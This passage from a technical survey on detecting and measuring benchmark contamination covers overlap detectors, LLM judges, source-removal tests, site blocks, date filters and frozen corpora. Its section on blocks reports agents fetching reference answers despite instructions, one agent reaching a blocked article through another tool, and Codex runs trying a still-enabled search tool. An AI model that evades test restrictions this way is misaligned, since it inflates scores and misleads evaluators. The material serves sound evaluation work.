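RETRO's overlap measure works in a similar way. The score depends on the longest unbroken match, so scattered matching phrases aren't added together, and the length of the page makes little difference. Its weakness is that a single edit can lower it sharply. If a page copies a question exactly except for one word in the middle, the score falls from 100% to slightly under 50%.

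The paper gives no cut-off for this score, so others can't exactly reproduce its rates of question-context leakage. The score also can't show whether the page contains the answer, so the researchers combined it with a language-model judge.

### Shared vocabulary

Liu and colleagues ignored word order when they removed copies of Wikipedia articles from their 2018 training data. For each section of an article, they counted how many of its distinct words also appeared on the web page, and took the highest result:

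r = highest value, over all sections, of (distinct words in both the section and the page) / (distinct words in the section)

A page counted as a copy if r was above 0.5. Because the test takes the maximum, it also detects pages that copy only one section. Extra text around the copy doesn't lower the score.

Extra text can raise the overlap score without any copying. A long page will often contain more than half the words of a short section on the same subject, since many of those words will be "the", "in" and the subject's name. Liu and colleagues published no error rate for their test. False alarms did them little harm, because the only loss was some useful pages, but the same test would be weak evidence that an agent had read a copy.

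### Near-duplicate search with MinHash

Jaccard similarity takes the length of both texts into account. It divides the number of distinct pieces (words or short sequences) that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Computing this for every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so researchers estimate it with MinHash. A hash function gives every piece an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number in each text. The two minimums agree only if the piece with the smallest number overall is in both texts. That piece is equally likely to be any of the pieces in the two texts combined, so the minimums agree with probability J. With 100 hash functions, two texts with a similarity of 0.7 will share about 70 minimums, give or take 5. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups texts that share several minimums,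 so the program compares only pairs that are likely to be similar.

Tseng and colleagues used this method in their search for LibriSpeech's books. They checked pairs by hand and found that a threshold of 0.7 separated duplicates from non-duplicates. Manual checking is a good way to set a threshold, but it can't reveal duplicates that the search didn't return.

The method suits the whole books that Tseng and colleagues compared because the two copies are about the same length. It would fail for a single transcript compared with a novel, because the transcript is a tiny share of the combined text. RETRO's filter had the same weakness with copied articles on long web pages. If an article has 1,000 distinct sequences and the page has those plus 3,000 others, J is only 0.25, while the 2018 test would give 1 because the page contains the entire article.

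### One passage and three other texts

Suppose the reference is this invented sentence of 20 words, 18 of them distinct:

"The lighthouse on Carrow Point first shone in 1871 and guided fishing boats home until the harbour closed in 1958."

A tester compares it with three other texts:

- **Edited copy:** "The lighthouse at Carrow Point first shone in 1871 and led fishing boats home until the port closed in 1958."
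- **Full rewording:** "From 1871 Carrow Point had a working beacon, which trawlers relied on for 87 years until their port shut."
- **Different lighthouse:** "The lighthouse on Skerry Head first shone in 1902 and guided fishing boats home until the harbour closed in 1964."

The table gives the scores, ignoring capitals and punctuation and measuring length in words.

| Detector | Edited copy | Full rewording | Different lighthouse |
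|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-word sequences found | 0/13 = 0% | 0/13 = 0% | 3/13 = 23% |
| Longest shared run ÷ length | 7/20 = 35% | 2/20 = 10% | 10/20 = 50% |
| 2018 test (copy if above 50%) | 15/18 = 83% | 5/18 = 28% | 14/18 = 78% |
| Jaccard, single words (duplicate if above 70%) | 15/21 = 71% | 5/32 = 16% | 14/22 = 64% |
| Jaccard, three-word sequences (duplicate if above 70%) | 9/27 = 33% | 0/35 = 0% | 10/26 = 38% |

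The edited copy differs from the reference in only three words, but they are spaced so that the two texts share no run of eight words, and a search for eight-word sequences misses the copy. The 2018 test flags it easily. Jaccard similarity flags it narrowly when computed on single words, but not when computed on three-word sequences. A threshold of 0.7 therefore means little unless the researchers also say what units they counted.

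The sentence about Skerry Head contains none of the reference's facts about Carrow Point, yet three of the five detectors score it higher than the edited copy. This is a realistic problem for Wikipedia references, since many Wikipedia articles follow the same template. None of the five detectors catches the full rewording, even though it contains every fact in the reference.

### Web addresses and titles

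Testers can also check only where the text came from. This is fast, and it works even when a commercial agent provides only a list of links. Wang and colleagues used two sets of patterns: one for sites that often host test questions, such as GitHub and the flashcard site Quizlet, and one for benchmark names.

Broad URL patterns, such as the word "test", flag many harmless pages, while specific ones miss copies on unlisted sites. Even a page with a matching URL may not contain the relevant question.

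Checking for titles has similar limits. The *SurveyLens* audit could not catch a report that used a survey without naming it. Tseng and colleagues' title search for Common Voice first had to find the exact sentence in Wikipedia, so it failed if "For over one hundred" became "For more than one hundred".

### A language model as judge

A language model can read both texts and judge whether they match, a method that depends less on exact wording. Its strictness depends on its instructions. Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the question, the correct answer and the retrieved text. They told it to report answer leakage only if the retrieved text contained long verbatim stretches of the question and explicitly paired them with the answer. A similar question about a patient of a different age did not count, nor did general medical information from which the agent could work out the answer.

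Two numbers describe how well such a detector works:

precision = (correctly flagged cases) / (all flagged cases)

recall = (correctly flagged cases) / (all real cases)

If a detector flags 20 pages and 18 of them really leak the answer, its precision is 90%. If 30 pages in total leak the answer, the detector's recall is 60%. Low precision makes leakage look more common than it is, and low recall makes it look rarer.

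Wang and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with human labels on two benchmarks. On the first 160 questions of Medbullets, the judge had 100% precision and 83.3% recall. On MedQA, its precision was 94.85%, but recall could not be measured because people checked only the cases the judge had flagged.

These results are encouraging but rest on very few cases. The judge flagged only 10 search steps in Medbullets, so a recall of 83.3% must mean that it found 5 of 6 real cases or 10 of 12. The true recall could plausibly be as low as about half. The MedQA figure corresponds to 37 correct decisions out of 39. The reviewers also applied the judge's strict definition, so a page that reworded the question and gave its answer would not count as a missed case, although it could help an agent just as much. The published rates of answer leakage are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

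A judge's precision also depends on how rare real matches are. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training items have the same content as a test item in different words. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items would raise about 100 false alarms for every 4 real matches. The researchers therefore used embeddings, lists of numbers representing each text's meaning, to find the training items most similar to each test item, and had the judge check only those.

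They checked their judge against 190 pairs from two programming benchmarks, which they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of unrelated ones. It did worse when one problem was a special case of the other, missing 30.4% of such pairs in one benchmark and 16.5% in the second.

### Paraphrase and translation

String matching compares wording, so it fails on paraphrases and on translations, which may share no words with the original. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested several detectors on MMLU questions in three subjects. Each test had 100 pairs of matching questions and 100 random pairs. The table shows the range of F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, across the subjects.

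| Detector | Unchanged question | English paraphrase | Chinese translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word sequences | 0.82–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, mainly English model | 0.98–0.995 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.94–1 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 as judge | 1 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The zero for paraphrases is partly a result of the researchers' method, which rejected any paraphrase that an overlap detector could still find. Real paraphrases will sometimes keep a run of ten words.

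Embeddings did better but are hard to use alone, because no single similarity threshold suits every subject. Questions in abstract algebra resemble one another so closely that a threshold of 0.4 flags many unrelated pairs. A threshold of 0.8 works for algebra but misses paraphrases in sociology.

Copies that overlap checks miss can still raise scores. Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on paraphrased MMLU questions for 16 epochs, and its MMLU score rose from 54.8 to between 86 and 90. Training on Chinese translations raised it to between 81 and 94, depending on whether they had also translated the answer options.

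Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar weakness in real training data. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found, and all the methods together removed 10.9% for one programming benchmark and 0.6% for the other. These figures probably understate how well string matching works. The data's developers had already run their own overlap filter, which may have removed many of the easy matches. The study also defined duplicates broadly, including programs that solve a more general version of the problem. A paraphrased encyclopedia article would probably keep more of the original wording, such as names and dates.

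Some newer methods fall between exact matching and judging by meaning. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches for sequences of similar words instead of identical ones. It lists 36 test items that only this search flagged, several of which were classed as real contamination after manual checks. Developers can also combine methods. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a check that first looks for exact matches, then flags items with more than half of their tokens in matching eight-token sequences, and finally searches by embedding.

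### Why similar output doesn't prove copying

If a task has only one natural answer, a system that does it well will match the reference without having seen it. A perfect speech recogniser reproduces every LibriSpeech transcript word for word. Translation allows more freedom, but short and formulaic sentences still have few good versions. For example, Kocyigit and colleagues found the test sentence "I give this book 10 stars!" in their training data, in both English and Czech, but many people could have written it independently.

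Exact matches are much more likely in short sentences than in long ones. Suppose two good translators choose the same next word 90% of the time, and each choice is independent. They would produce identical translations of a five-word sentence 59% of the time (0.9^5), but of a 40-word sentence only about 1.5% of the time (0.9^40). On a test of 1,000 five-word sentences, we would expect around 590 exact matches even without copying.

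Testers need to know how much overlap to expect from a system that hasn't copied the source. One way to estimate this is to measure how closely a system with no access to the source matches the same references. The FLORES team did something similar when they used a second translation engine for comparison, because the translation of an easy sentence would resemble both engines' output. Shared mistakes are also strong evidence of copying, because a system working independently is unlikely to make the same spelling error as the reference.

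## Testing a gain by taking the source away

Overlap shows that a system could have copied, but not that copying raised its score. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 52% of Natural Questions overlapped with the model's training data, with virtually no effect on the score.

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks AI agents on public benchmarks. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who tested paraphrase detectors.) For each set-up, they asked whether answers could have leaked through training data, searches during the test, or the testing software. They could not rule out any of these 27 possibilities, but they confirmed a leak in only four set-ups, each time through the testing software. Confirming a leak doesn't show how much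 it changed the score.

To measure inflation, testers need S0, the score the system would have had without access to the source. To compare a new system with an old one, they need to know how much of the gain would remain if neither could reach the source. The table lists five ways to estimate this, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Sign of a real gain | How a leaked gain could still pass | How a real gain could fail |
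|---|---|---|---|
| Drop leaked items | Same gain on the other items | The detector missed some leaks | The new system is better at the kind of item dropped |
| Block a site | Same gain with the site blocked | Other sites have copies | The site also had ordinary information |
| Remove documents from an index | Same gain without them | Near-copies remain, or the system learned the text in training | The system also lost legitimate evidence |
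| Use new questions or references | Same gain on the new material | The new material is too close to the old | The new references are weak or the questions are a poor match |
| Retrain without the source | Same gain after retraining | Other copies remain in the training data | The system lost useful practice |

### Dropping the leaked items

Dropping leaked items takes little work because testers only have to recalculate the score, but it assumes that those items would otherwise have been as hard as the rest. *Gaperon* (2025) found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model. OLMo-2 scored 11.0 points higher on those questions than on others in the humanities, but Llama 3.1, from a different developer, had a larger gap, 14.2 points. Either the questions were easier or Llama had also trained on them, and the comparison can't show which.

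The choice of cut-off can make the split worse. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) tested a version of Singh and colleagues' rule, which picks the cut-off with the clearest effect. On simulated benchmarks where 30% of the items were contaminated, the rule flagged about 60%.

Comparing the result with random removal at least shows whether a fall in score is larger than chance would produce. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) made this comparison for models that answer spoken questions. It tested them without the flagged questions, then without the same number of randomly chosen questions, repeating the random removal 100 times. Only one of the twelve comparisons, which covered four models and three benchmarks, showed a fall that was significant at the paper's 1% threshold, and the paper concluded that contamination had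 no major effect.

Their results for one benchmark, Spoken-LLaMA-Questions, suggest otherwise. The researchers had flagged 23 of its 300 questions for sharing phrases with the text behind two synthetic speech collections, Krist and Quest. Krist matched 20 of the flagged questions, and Quest matched only 5. The published scores imply the following results for the four models, all of which had also trained on speech from the web.

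| Synthetic training data | Flagged questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Krist | 16 of 23 (70%) | 51% |
| Mostly Krist, some Quest | 18 of 23 (78%) | 48% |
| Krist and Quest in similar amounts | 17 of 23 (74%) | 47% |
| Quest only | 14 of 23 (61%) | 67% |

The three models trained on Krist did 19 to 30 points better on the flagged questions than on the rest, while the Quest-only model did slightly worse. If the flagged questions were simply easier, the Quest-only model should have done better on them too. The results fit inflation of about two points in the three models' overall scores. However, Krist may also have taught those models more about the subjects in general, and with only 23 questions the evidence is weak.

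### Adding a control group

A control group of similar items from outside the benchmark can change what a result appears to mean. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real bugs in Python software, given the bug reports. Earlier researchers found that models could often name the file that needed fixing without seeing any code, and took this as a sign of memorization.

Yang and colleagues checked this by pairing 199 SWE-bench issues with 199 issues outside the benchmark from the same software projects. The issues in each pair had similar dates and lengths, and their fixes changed a similar number of files.

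The researchers first looked for file names in the text. In 63 of the benchmark issues (31.7%) and 57 of the control issues (28.6%), they found the exact name or path of a file that the fix had changed. The difference of three points is well within chance. People who report bugs often name the file. These cues don't show that the benchmark is unusual, but they make the file easier to guess, so testers still have to allow for them.

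Yang and colleagues then dropped every pair in which either issue contained a cue, along with one pair that described the same bug twice. On the remaining 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 named a correct file within three guesses for 71% of the benchmark issues and 61% of the control issues. Without the controls, the 71% could look like strong evidence of memorisation. The 10-point gap had a 95% interval from −3 to 23. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 64% and 57%, and its 7-point gap had an interval from −7 to 21.

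These gaps are inconclusive, and a larger sample would not settle their cause. People selected the SWE-bench Verified issues for clarity, which could make their files easier to guess. The control issues were also public before GPT-4.1's training data ended, so memorization may have raised both scores. Comparing the two groups therefore measures only how much of the result is specific to the benchmark.

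### Blocking a site

Blocking a site is usually better than dropping items because the agent answers the same questions again, so differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. For example, blocking Hugging Face revealed an effect on GPQA that did not show up in the comparison with clean questions. But search results change over time, and an agent may take different steps on each run. Testers should therefore also repeat the unblocked run to see how much the score varies without blocking.

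Turning off search is a poor substitute for blocking the source, because it also removes ordinary information. In the medical study by Wang and colleagues, leaked answers explained very little of the benefit of search on MedXpertQA.

### Removing documents from an index

With a fixed index, testers know which documents an agent can find and can remove some of them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides such an index for questions from BrowseComp. Given the questions and their answers, OpenAI's o3 model searched for web pages that supported each clue, and people then checked the pages. The index also contains irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

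*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed all the supporting documents from this index and left the others in place. Six models could still search but could no longer find evidence for the correct answer. The table compares their scores with the same models' scores when answering from memory, without search. A question counts as correct if at least one of four attempts is right.

| Model | Search without supporting documents | No search | Difference |
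|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 8.0% | 44.5% | −36.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.3% | 25.5% | −23.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.8% | 19.7% | −16.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.0% | 22.5% | −15.5 |
| GLM 5.0 | 7.4% | 21.3% | −13.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 9.4% | 23.3% | −13.9 |

Every model scored lower with this search than without search. MiniMax M2.5 dropped the most, from 44.5% when answering from memory to 8.0% with this search, so the drop doesn't compare a full index with a reduced one. With working search tools, MiniMax scored about 73% on BrowseComp.

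The researchers attribute the drops to what they call intrinsic knowledge dependence. They think an agent often guesses an answer from memory, searches for confirmation, and gives up even a correct guess if it finds none. Their analysis of the searches offers some support. More than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When agents did retrieve supporting evidence, they used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

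The drops in score are still a poor measure of inflation, partly because the researchers removed all the evidence for the answer, including evidence that a good researcher would legitimately use. Even a perfect searcher with no prior knowledge would have failed almost every question in this test. S0 should be the score without the reference source but with ordinary evidence available.

The hard negatives also stayed in the index, where agents could retrieve them but a model answering from memory could not. With the useful documents gone, the hard negatives probably took up more of the top search results and led agents towards wrong answers.

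The instructions differed too. The researchers told models without search to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. The usual instructions for models with search were to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed those instructions and declined to guess would have lost points, even if its best guess was right. Scoring the best of four attempts increases this disadvantage, because it rewards a model for making several different guesses.

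A fairer test would remove only the document that the reference came from and keep the instructions the same. It would compare the resulting score with the score on the full index and with the score after removing an equally relevant document instead. If both removals lower the score equally, the system probably just needs evidence. If removing the source lowers it much more, the system depends on that particular text.

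A score that holds up after the source is removed doesn't prove a real gain, because the system may have learned the source in training. MiniMax scored 44.5% without search, which shows how much a model can sometimes answer without documents.

### Copying the closest passage

A simple baseline shows how high a system could score just by copying. For each item, a program searches the source using only the question or title and submits the closest passage unchanged. Testers score that passage with the same metric they use for the system's output.

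The program must not use the reference to choose the passage, or the baseline becomes an upper limit that no real system could be expected to reach. The best-scoring copied answers in the study by Krishna and colleagues were such a limit.

If a system scores far above the baseline, copying whole passages can't explain its score, though the system may still be copying shorter pieces. If the two scores are close, the benchmark can't distinguish the system from a program that only copies. Even then, the system may have done the task, especially if the correct output naturally resembles the source, as in the Cantonese translation study.

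Testers can also use the baseline to check whether the removal worked. If it scores 45 with the full index and 18 after they remove the sources, the removal probably succeeded. If it still scores 40, the index must contain near-copies that they missed.

### New questions

Testers can avoid the old source by writing new questions. LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. The questions start from six regularly updated sources, including databases of films, sports matches, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and leave out widely reported events. Reviewers rejected a question if older pages could replace all of its recent evidence, or if any of three people could solve it within 30 minutes.

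Without search, every model tested scored below 2%. With search, eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drops as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its scores give a range of 14 to 36.

The new questions could have been harder, so the researchers gave both sets to people who had not helped write them. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two sets were equally hard for agents. The agents all used the same search service, which might be worse at finding obscure recent pages than older ones. Background knowledge is also legitimately useful in research, so a lower score without it doesn't necessarily mean that the BrowseComp scores were inflated.

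Differences between the models are more informative, because all of them faced the same new questions. MiniMax M2.5 led DeepSeek v3.2 by 9.0 points on BrowseComp but trailed it by 9.6 on the new set. Harder questions alone probably wouldn't reverse their order. The reversal is consistent with MiniMax's high score when answering from memory, but it doesn't show whether MiniMax had seen the BrowseComp answers or just knew a lot.

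The paper also claims that the old rankings no longer reliably predict performance. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings. That result depends heavily on DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.92.

### New wordings

It is cheaper to reword the old questions, but the result is harder to interpret. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, wrote two new versions of each question with the same facts, numbers and answer. They subtracted a model's accuracy on the new versions from its accuracy on the original. Because a new wording can be slightly harder in itself, they also measured this gap on private questions that nobody had published:

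gap on public questions = effect of exposure + effect of rewording

If the gap is 6 points on public questions and 2 on private ones, exposure accounts for about 4 points, provided rewording has a similar effect on both sets. Opoku and Banahene allow for some difference in that effect by widening the interval around their estimate.

Opoku and Banahene compared accuracy on original and reworded questions in five open models, using 200 arithmetic questions from GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC. They found no advantage for the original wording that pointed to exposure. They then trained four models on the original wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 on wordings the models had not seen, so the test could detect only about 6 of the 25 points. They estimate that it missed 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. When a model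 has learned the answers, its score on reworded questions is inflated too, so finding no gap between the two scores is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

### New references

For translation and other tasks scored by overlap with a reference, testers can keep the same inputs and replace the references. A system that reproduces the old references then loses most of its advantage. When Kloudová and colleagues did this, the engine whose output was post-edited to make the original Czech references fell from first place to well behind its rival.

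A lower score against a new reference can also mean that the reference is weak. Kim and colleagues show how large this effect might be, using two human translations of the same English texts into German. They treated one translation as a system's output and scored it against the other with chrF, using only the 288 passages where experts had found no errors in the scored translation. It scored 59.9 where the reference was also free of marked errors and 52.2 where the reference had errors. The scored translation was sound in both groups, so leakage did not cause the difference of nearly 8 points.

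The faulty references probably don't explain all of it either. COMETKiwi, a metric that doesn't use a reference, also gave lower scores to the second group, which suggests that those passages differed in other ways, such as difficulty.

Testers should therefore score several systems against the new reference and see whether the suspected system's score drops more than the others'. A weak reference tends to lower all the scores without changing the systems' order much. Kim and colleagues tested this by damaging references in seven ways and ranking nine systems. For five of the seven types of damage, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order.

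Replacing names caused the largest disruption, reversing up to 8 pairs under chrF. That result is doubtful because chrF scores also rose by 43 points on average. Changing a few names can't make a reference that much more similar to a system's output, so the increase may come from how GPT-5.5 rewrote the references.

### Retraining without the source

Retraining is the strongest test because it produces a system that never learned from the source. The speech and translation experiments described earlier used retraining to distinguish whether a system had been exposed to the source from whether that exposure had an effect. Retraining is also the most expensive test, and usually only the developer can do it.

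Removing text also makes the training set smaller, which could lower the score by itself. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) avoided this by giving the clean model the same number of training examples as the contaminated one. The replacement text should also be similar in kind. The LibriSpeech experiment replaced the leaked books with other old books.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, found that scores fell substantially on several benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, when the developers removed contaminated data from a late stage of training. But they removed the benchmarks' training questions as well as their test questions, so some of the fall may come from losing legitimate practice. On GSM8K, which had leaked completely, the score was higher without the leaked data. One suggested reason is that the leaked copies had a different format from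 the test.

If a system scores lower after a source is removed, a second benchmark of the same skill can help show whether it lost useful practice or access to the answers. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared contaminated and clean models on a leaked benchmark and an unleaked one that tested the same skill. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, widened the contaminated models' lead only on the leaked benchmark, which suggests that the gain was inflated. Reinforcement learning widened their lead on both, so part of that gain probably reflected real ability.

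### A worked example

Suppose the old version of a search agent scores 60% on 1,000 questions taken from published surveys, and the new version scores 72%. The developers run both versions again with the source surveys removed from the index. As a control, they put the surveys back, remove the same number of equally relevant documents, and rerun both versions. Finally, they write 1,000 new questions from surveys that appeared after both versions were trained, and keep those surveys out of the index.

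| Condition | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full index | 60% | 72% | 12 |
| Source surveys removed | 57% | 63% | 6 |
| Other relevant documents removed | 58% | 68% | 10 |
| New questions | 52% | 59% | 7 |

Removing the surveys lowers the new version's score by 9 points and the old version's by 3. Removing other relevant documents instead, as a control, lowers the scores by 4 and 2 points, so only 5 and 1 points are specific to the surveys. The gain is therefore inflated by about 5 − 1 = 4 points, which leaves a real gain of 8. Without the control, the developers would have estimated the inflation at 9 − 3 = 6 points.

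The new questions give a gain of 7 points, which implies inflation of 5. The old version also fell by 8 points on them, so they may just be harder, and the new version's fall from 72% to 59% does not mean that its original score was inflated by 13 points.

The two estimates of the real gain, 8 and 7 points, are close even though the tests have different weaknesses. Removing documents can't erase what a model learned in training, and new questions may differ from the old ones in ways that favour one version. If the two versions get different results on a quarter of the questions, the gain on the new questions has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the 5-point difference between that gain and the original one has a margin of about 4. The new version is therefore very likely better, but the inflation could be from about 1 to 9 points.

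## Keeping the source out of reach and reporting what was checked

Removing the source after a test shows how much the score depended on it. Testers can also try to keep the source out of reach from the start, and the table compares the main ways to do this.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site exclusion list | Known addresses of the source and its copies | Finding the copies; losing some useful pages | Unlisted copies, tools that bypass the list, text learned in training |
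| Date limit | Pages dated after a cut-off | Recent evidence | Old pages with new content, wrong dates, text learned in training |
| Private or newly written references | Copying of a published reference | Expert time; outsiders can't check private references | Leaks from insiders, exposure after release |
| Altered questions | Answers from memory | Some questions become harder or faulty | Live search, which can't find invented facts |
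| Frozen corpus | Pages outside the set, changes in the web | Building and checking the set | The source itself if it is in the set, text learned in training |

Only new references and altered questions do anything about text that a model has already learned.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a block

Telling an agent not to use a site doesn't prevent it from doing so, and agents don't always follow such instructions, as the Wikipedia ban in *Wiki Live Challenge* showed. An agent that does follow them may still read part of the source in a search snippet or open a copy it doesn't recognise. A technical block removes the text before the agent sees it.

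In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of blocking access to the source. Their questions and reference answers come from systematic reviews published by Cochrane, a medical research organisation. A program between the agent and its tools deletes search results that come from Cochrane's site, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own titles, or were published after the review. It also withholds any page the agent opens if the page contains "Cochrane" or the review's title.

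Without the block, agents fetched the reference conclusion even when told not to. The block lowered the F1 scores of all eight systems by 0.020 to 0.172. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the correctness and coverage of a system's facts. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research fell from 0.508 to 0.337. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 with no tools, 0.382 with open search and 0.297 with the block, losing almost all its gain from search. Nobody ran a control that removed other relevant pages, so some of these drops may come from losing legitimate evidence.

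The researchers checked the filter by hand on 150 tool outputs, half of which it had removed. Their published precision and recall imply that 5 of the 75 removals were wrong and that 2 of the 75 outputs it let through contained leaks. The missed leaks were indirect, such as news coverage of a review. This is a good result for a single output, but an agent receives many. If leaks were independent, an agent that received ten outputs the filter had let through per question would see a leak on about a quarter of the questions.

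A block also has to cover every tool. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a review's permanent identifier from memory, used the page-reading tool to query the Europe PMC database, and received the article. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the researchers had switched off web search in OpenAI's Codex, but another tool could still search the web. Logs recorded attempts to use that tool in 15 of 8,424 runs, and the researchers excluded every batch that contained such an attempt.

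Testers therefore need to inspect the logs even when they use a block. *ResearchGym* (2026) blocked 31 mirrors or archived copies, among other addresses, for just five research tasks, and had GPT-5 inspect 46 runs for cheating. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) acknowledges that its exclusion list might be incomplete, so it had a language model audit all 60 runs. When a test uses its own closed set of sites, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests allowing only approved addresses. This is safer because if testers forget an address, the agent loses some evidence instead of gaining access to the answer.

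Logs are also useful for checking how well a weaker safeguard worked. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) asks agents to predict the order of experimental results and instructs them not to use the source study. A scan found that tools had returned an identifier of that study in 110 of 1,300 runs, but those runs did not score significantly higher than the others. The benchmark also has 16 private tasks based on unpublished results, and 12 of 13 agent configurations beat random rankings on them. This is evidence of some real ability, although beating chance is a low bar and doesn't rule out inflation in the public scores.

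### Date limits let later text through

A date limit should exclude a reference published after the cut-off, along with its copies. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether search engines enforce such limits. They collected about 100 pages for each of 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, using Google's date filter to exclude pages from after the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then judged how much each page revealed about later events.

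On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major later information, and 41% had at least one that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A question counts even if only one page in a hundred is flagged, so the judge's false alarms could raise these figures noticeably. But the problem is clearly common, since about a third of all pages contained some later information.

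The later text got in through several routes:

- Editors had updated an old page. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- A sidebar on an old article showed recent headlines.
- The page gave a wrong date for its last update.
- A page revealed an outcome by omission, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict running to 2025 mentioned no war.

The researchers measured the effect by giving a model different groups of pages for 93 questions. They scored its forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The model scored 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. Leaks would probably improve an ordinary forecast less, because the researchers chose questions with at least one page that revealed the answer and left out the clean pages that would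 normally appear with it.

Even if a date-limited search returns only old pages, their ranking can reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a search for "October 7", limited to pre-2022 pages, favours articles about conflict in the Middle East. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a date filter, a model that screens the results, date limits on other tools, and a block on pages that announce outcomes. These measures address pages that leak later information but don't correct the ranking.

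### How BrowseComp-Plus built its frozen corpus

A frozen corpus replaces live search with a fixed set of documents. BrowseComp's makers had published only questions and short answers, so the team behind *BrowseComp-Plus* had to find the supporting pages:

1. OpenAI's o3, which had been given the answers, failed to provide supporting pages for 124 of the 1,266 questions. The team dropped another 137 because at least one page would not download.
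2. Fourteen students checked the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether the pages together were enough to answer the question. If not, they searched for better pages for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.
3. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones. The team searched Google for each of these and downloaded up to 100 results as distractors.

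The final set has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents and 76 distractors per question. The students spent over 400 hours on the work and agreed on more than 80% of the samples they cross-checked. As a further check, the team gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and people confirmed that the documents contained the answers to the rest.

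In the main tests, every agent searched the same documents, and each search returned the first 512 tokens of the top five results. Nearly all the models also had the same prompt. The team could then change either the search tool or the model alone. The table shows accuracy with no search, with BM25 (which matches words), and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B (which matches meaning).

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
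|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% |

Replacing BM25 with a better search tool raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and more than doubled Opus 4's. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a small lead over Opus 4 with BM25 but trailed it by 7 points with the better tool. Comparing two agents that each use their own search service can therefore put them in the wrong order. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google, but we can't tell from that result whether the difference from its 70.1% with the better tool comes from how Google ranks pages or from which pages it covers.

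A frozen corpus can't fix leakage through a model's training data. In the no-search column, GPT-5 and o3 answered so many questions from memory that the team suggests they may have trained on BrowseComp.

A frozen corpus can still contain the reference source. BrowseComp-Plus deliberately includes the supporting pages because finding them is the task. If the reference is a survey or a Wikipedia article, testers still have to remove it and its copies, but the removed text can't reappear because the corpus doesn't change.

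### What a fixed set of documents loses

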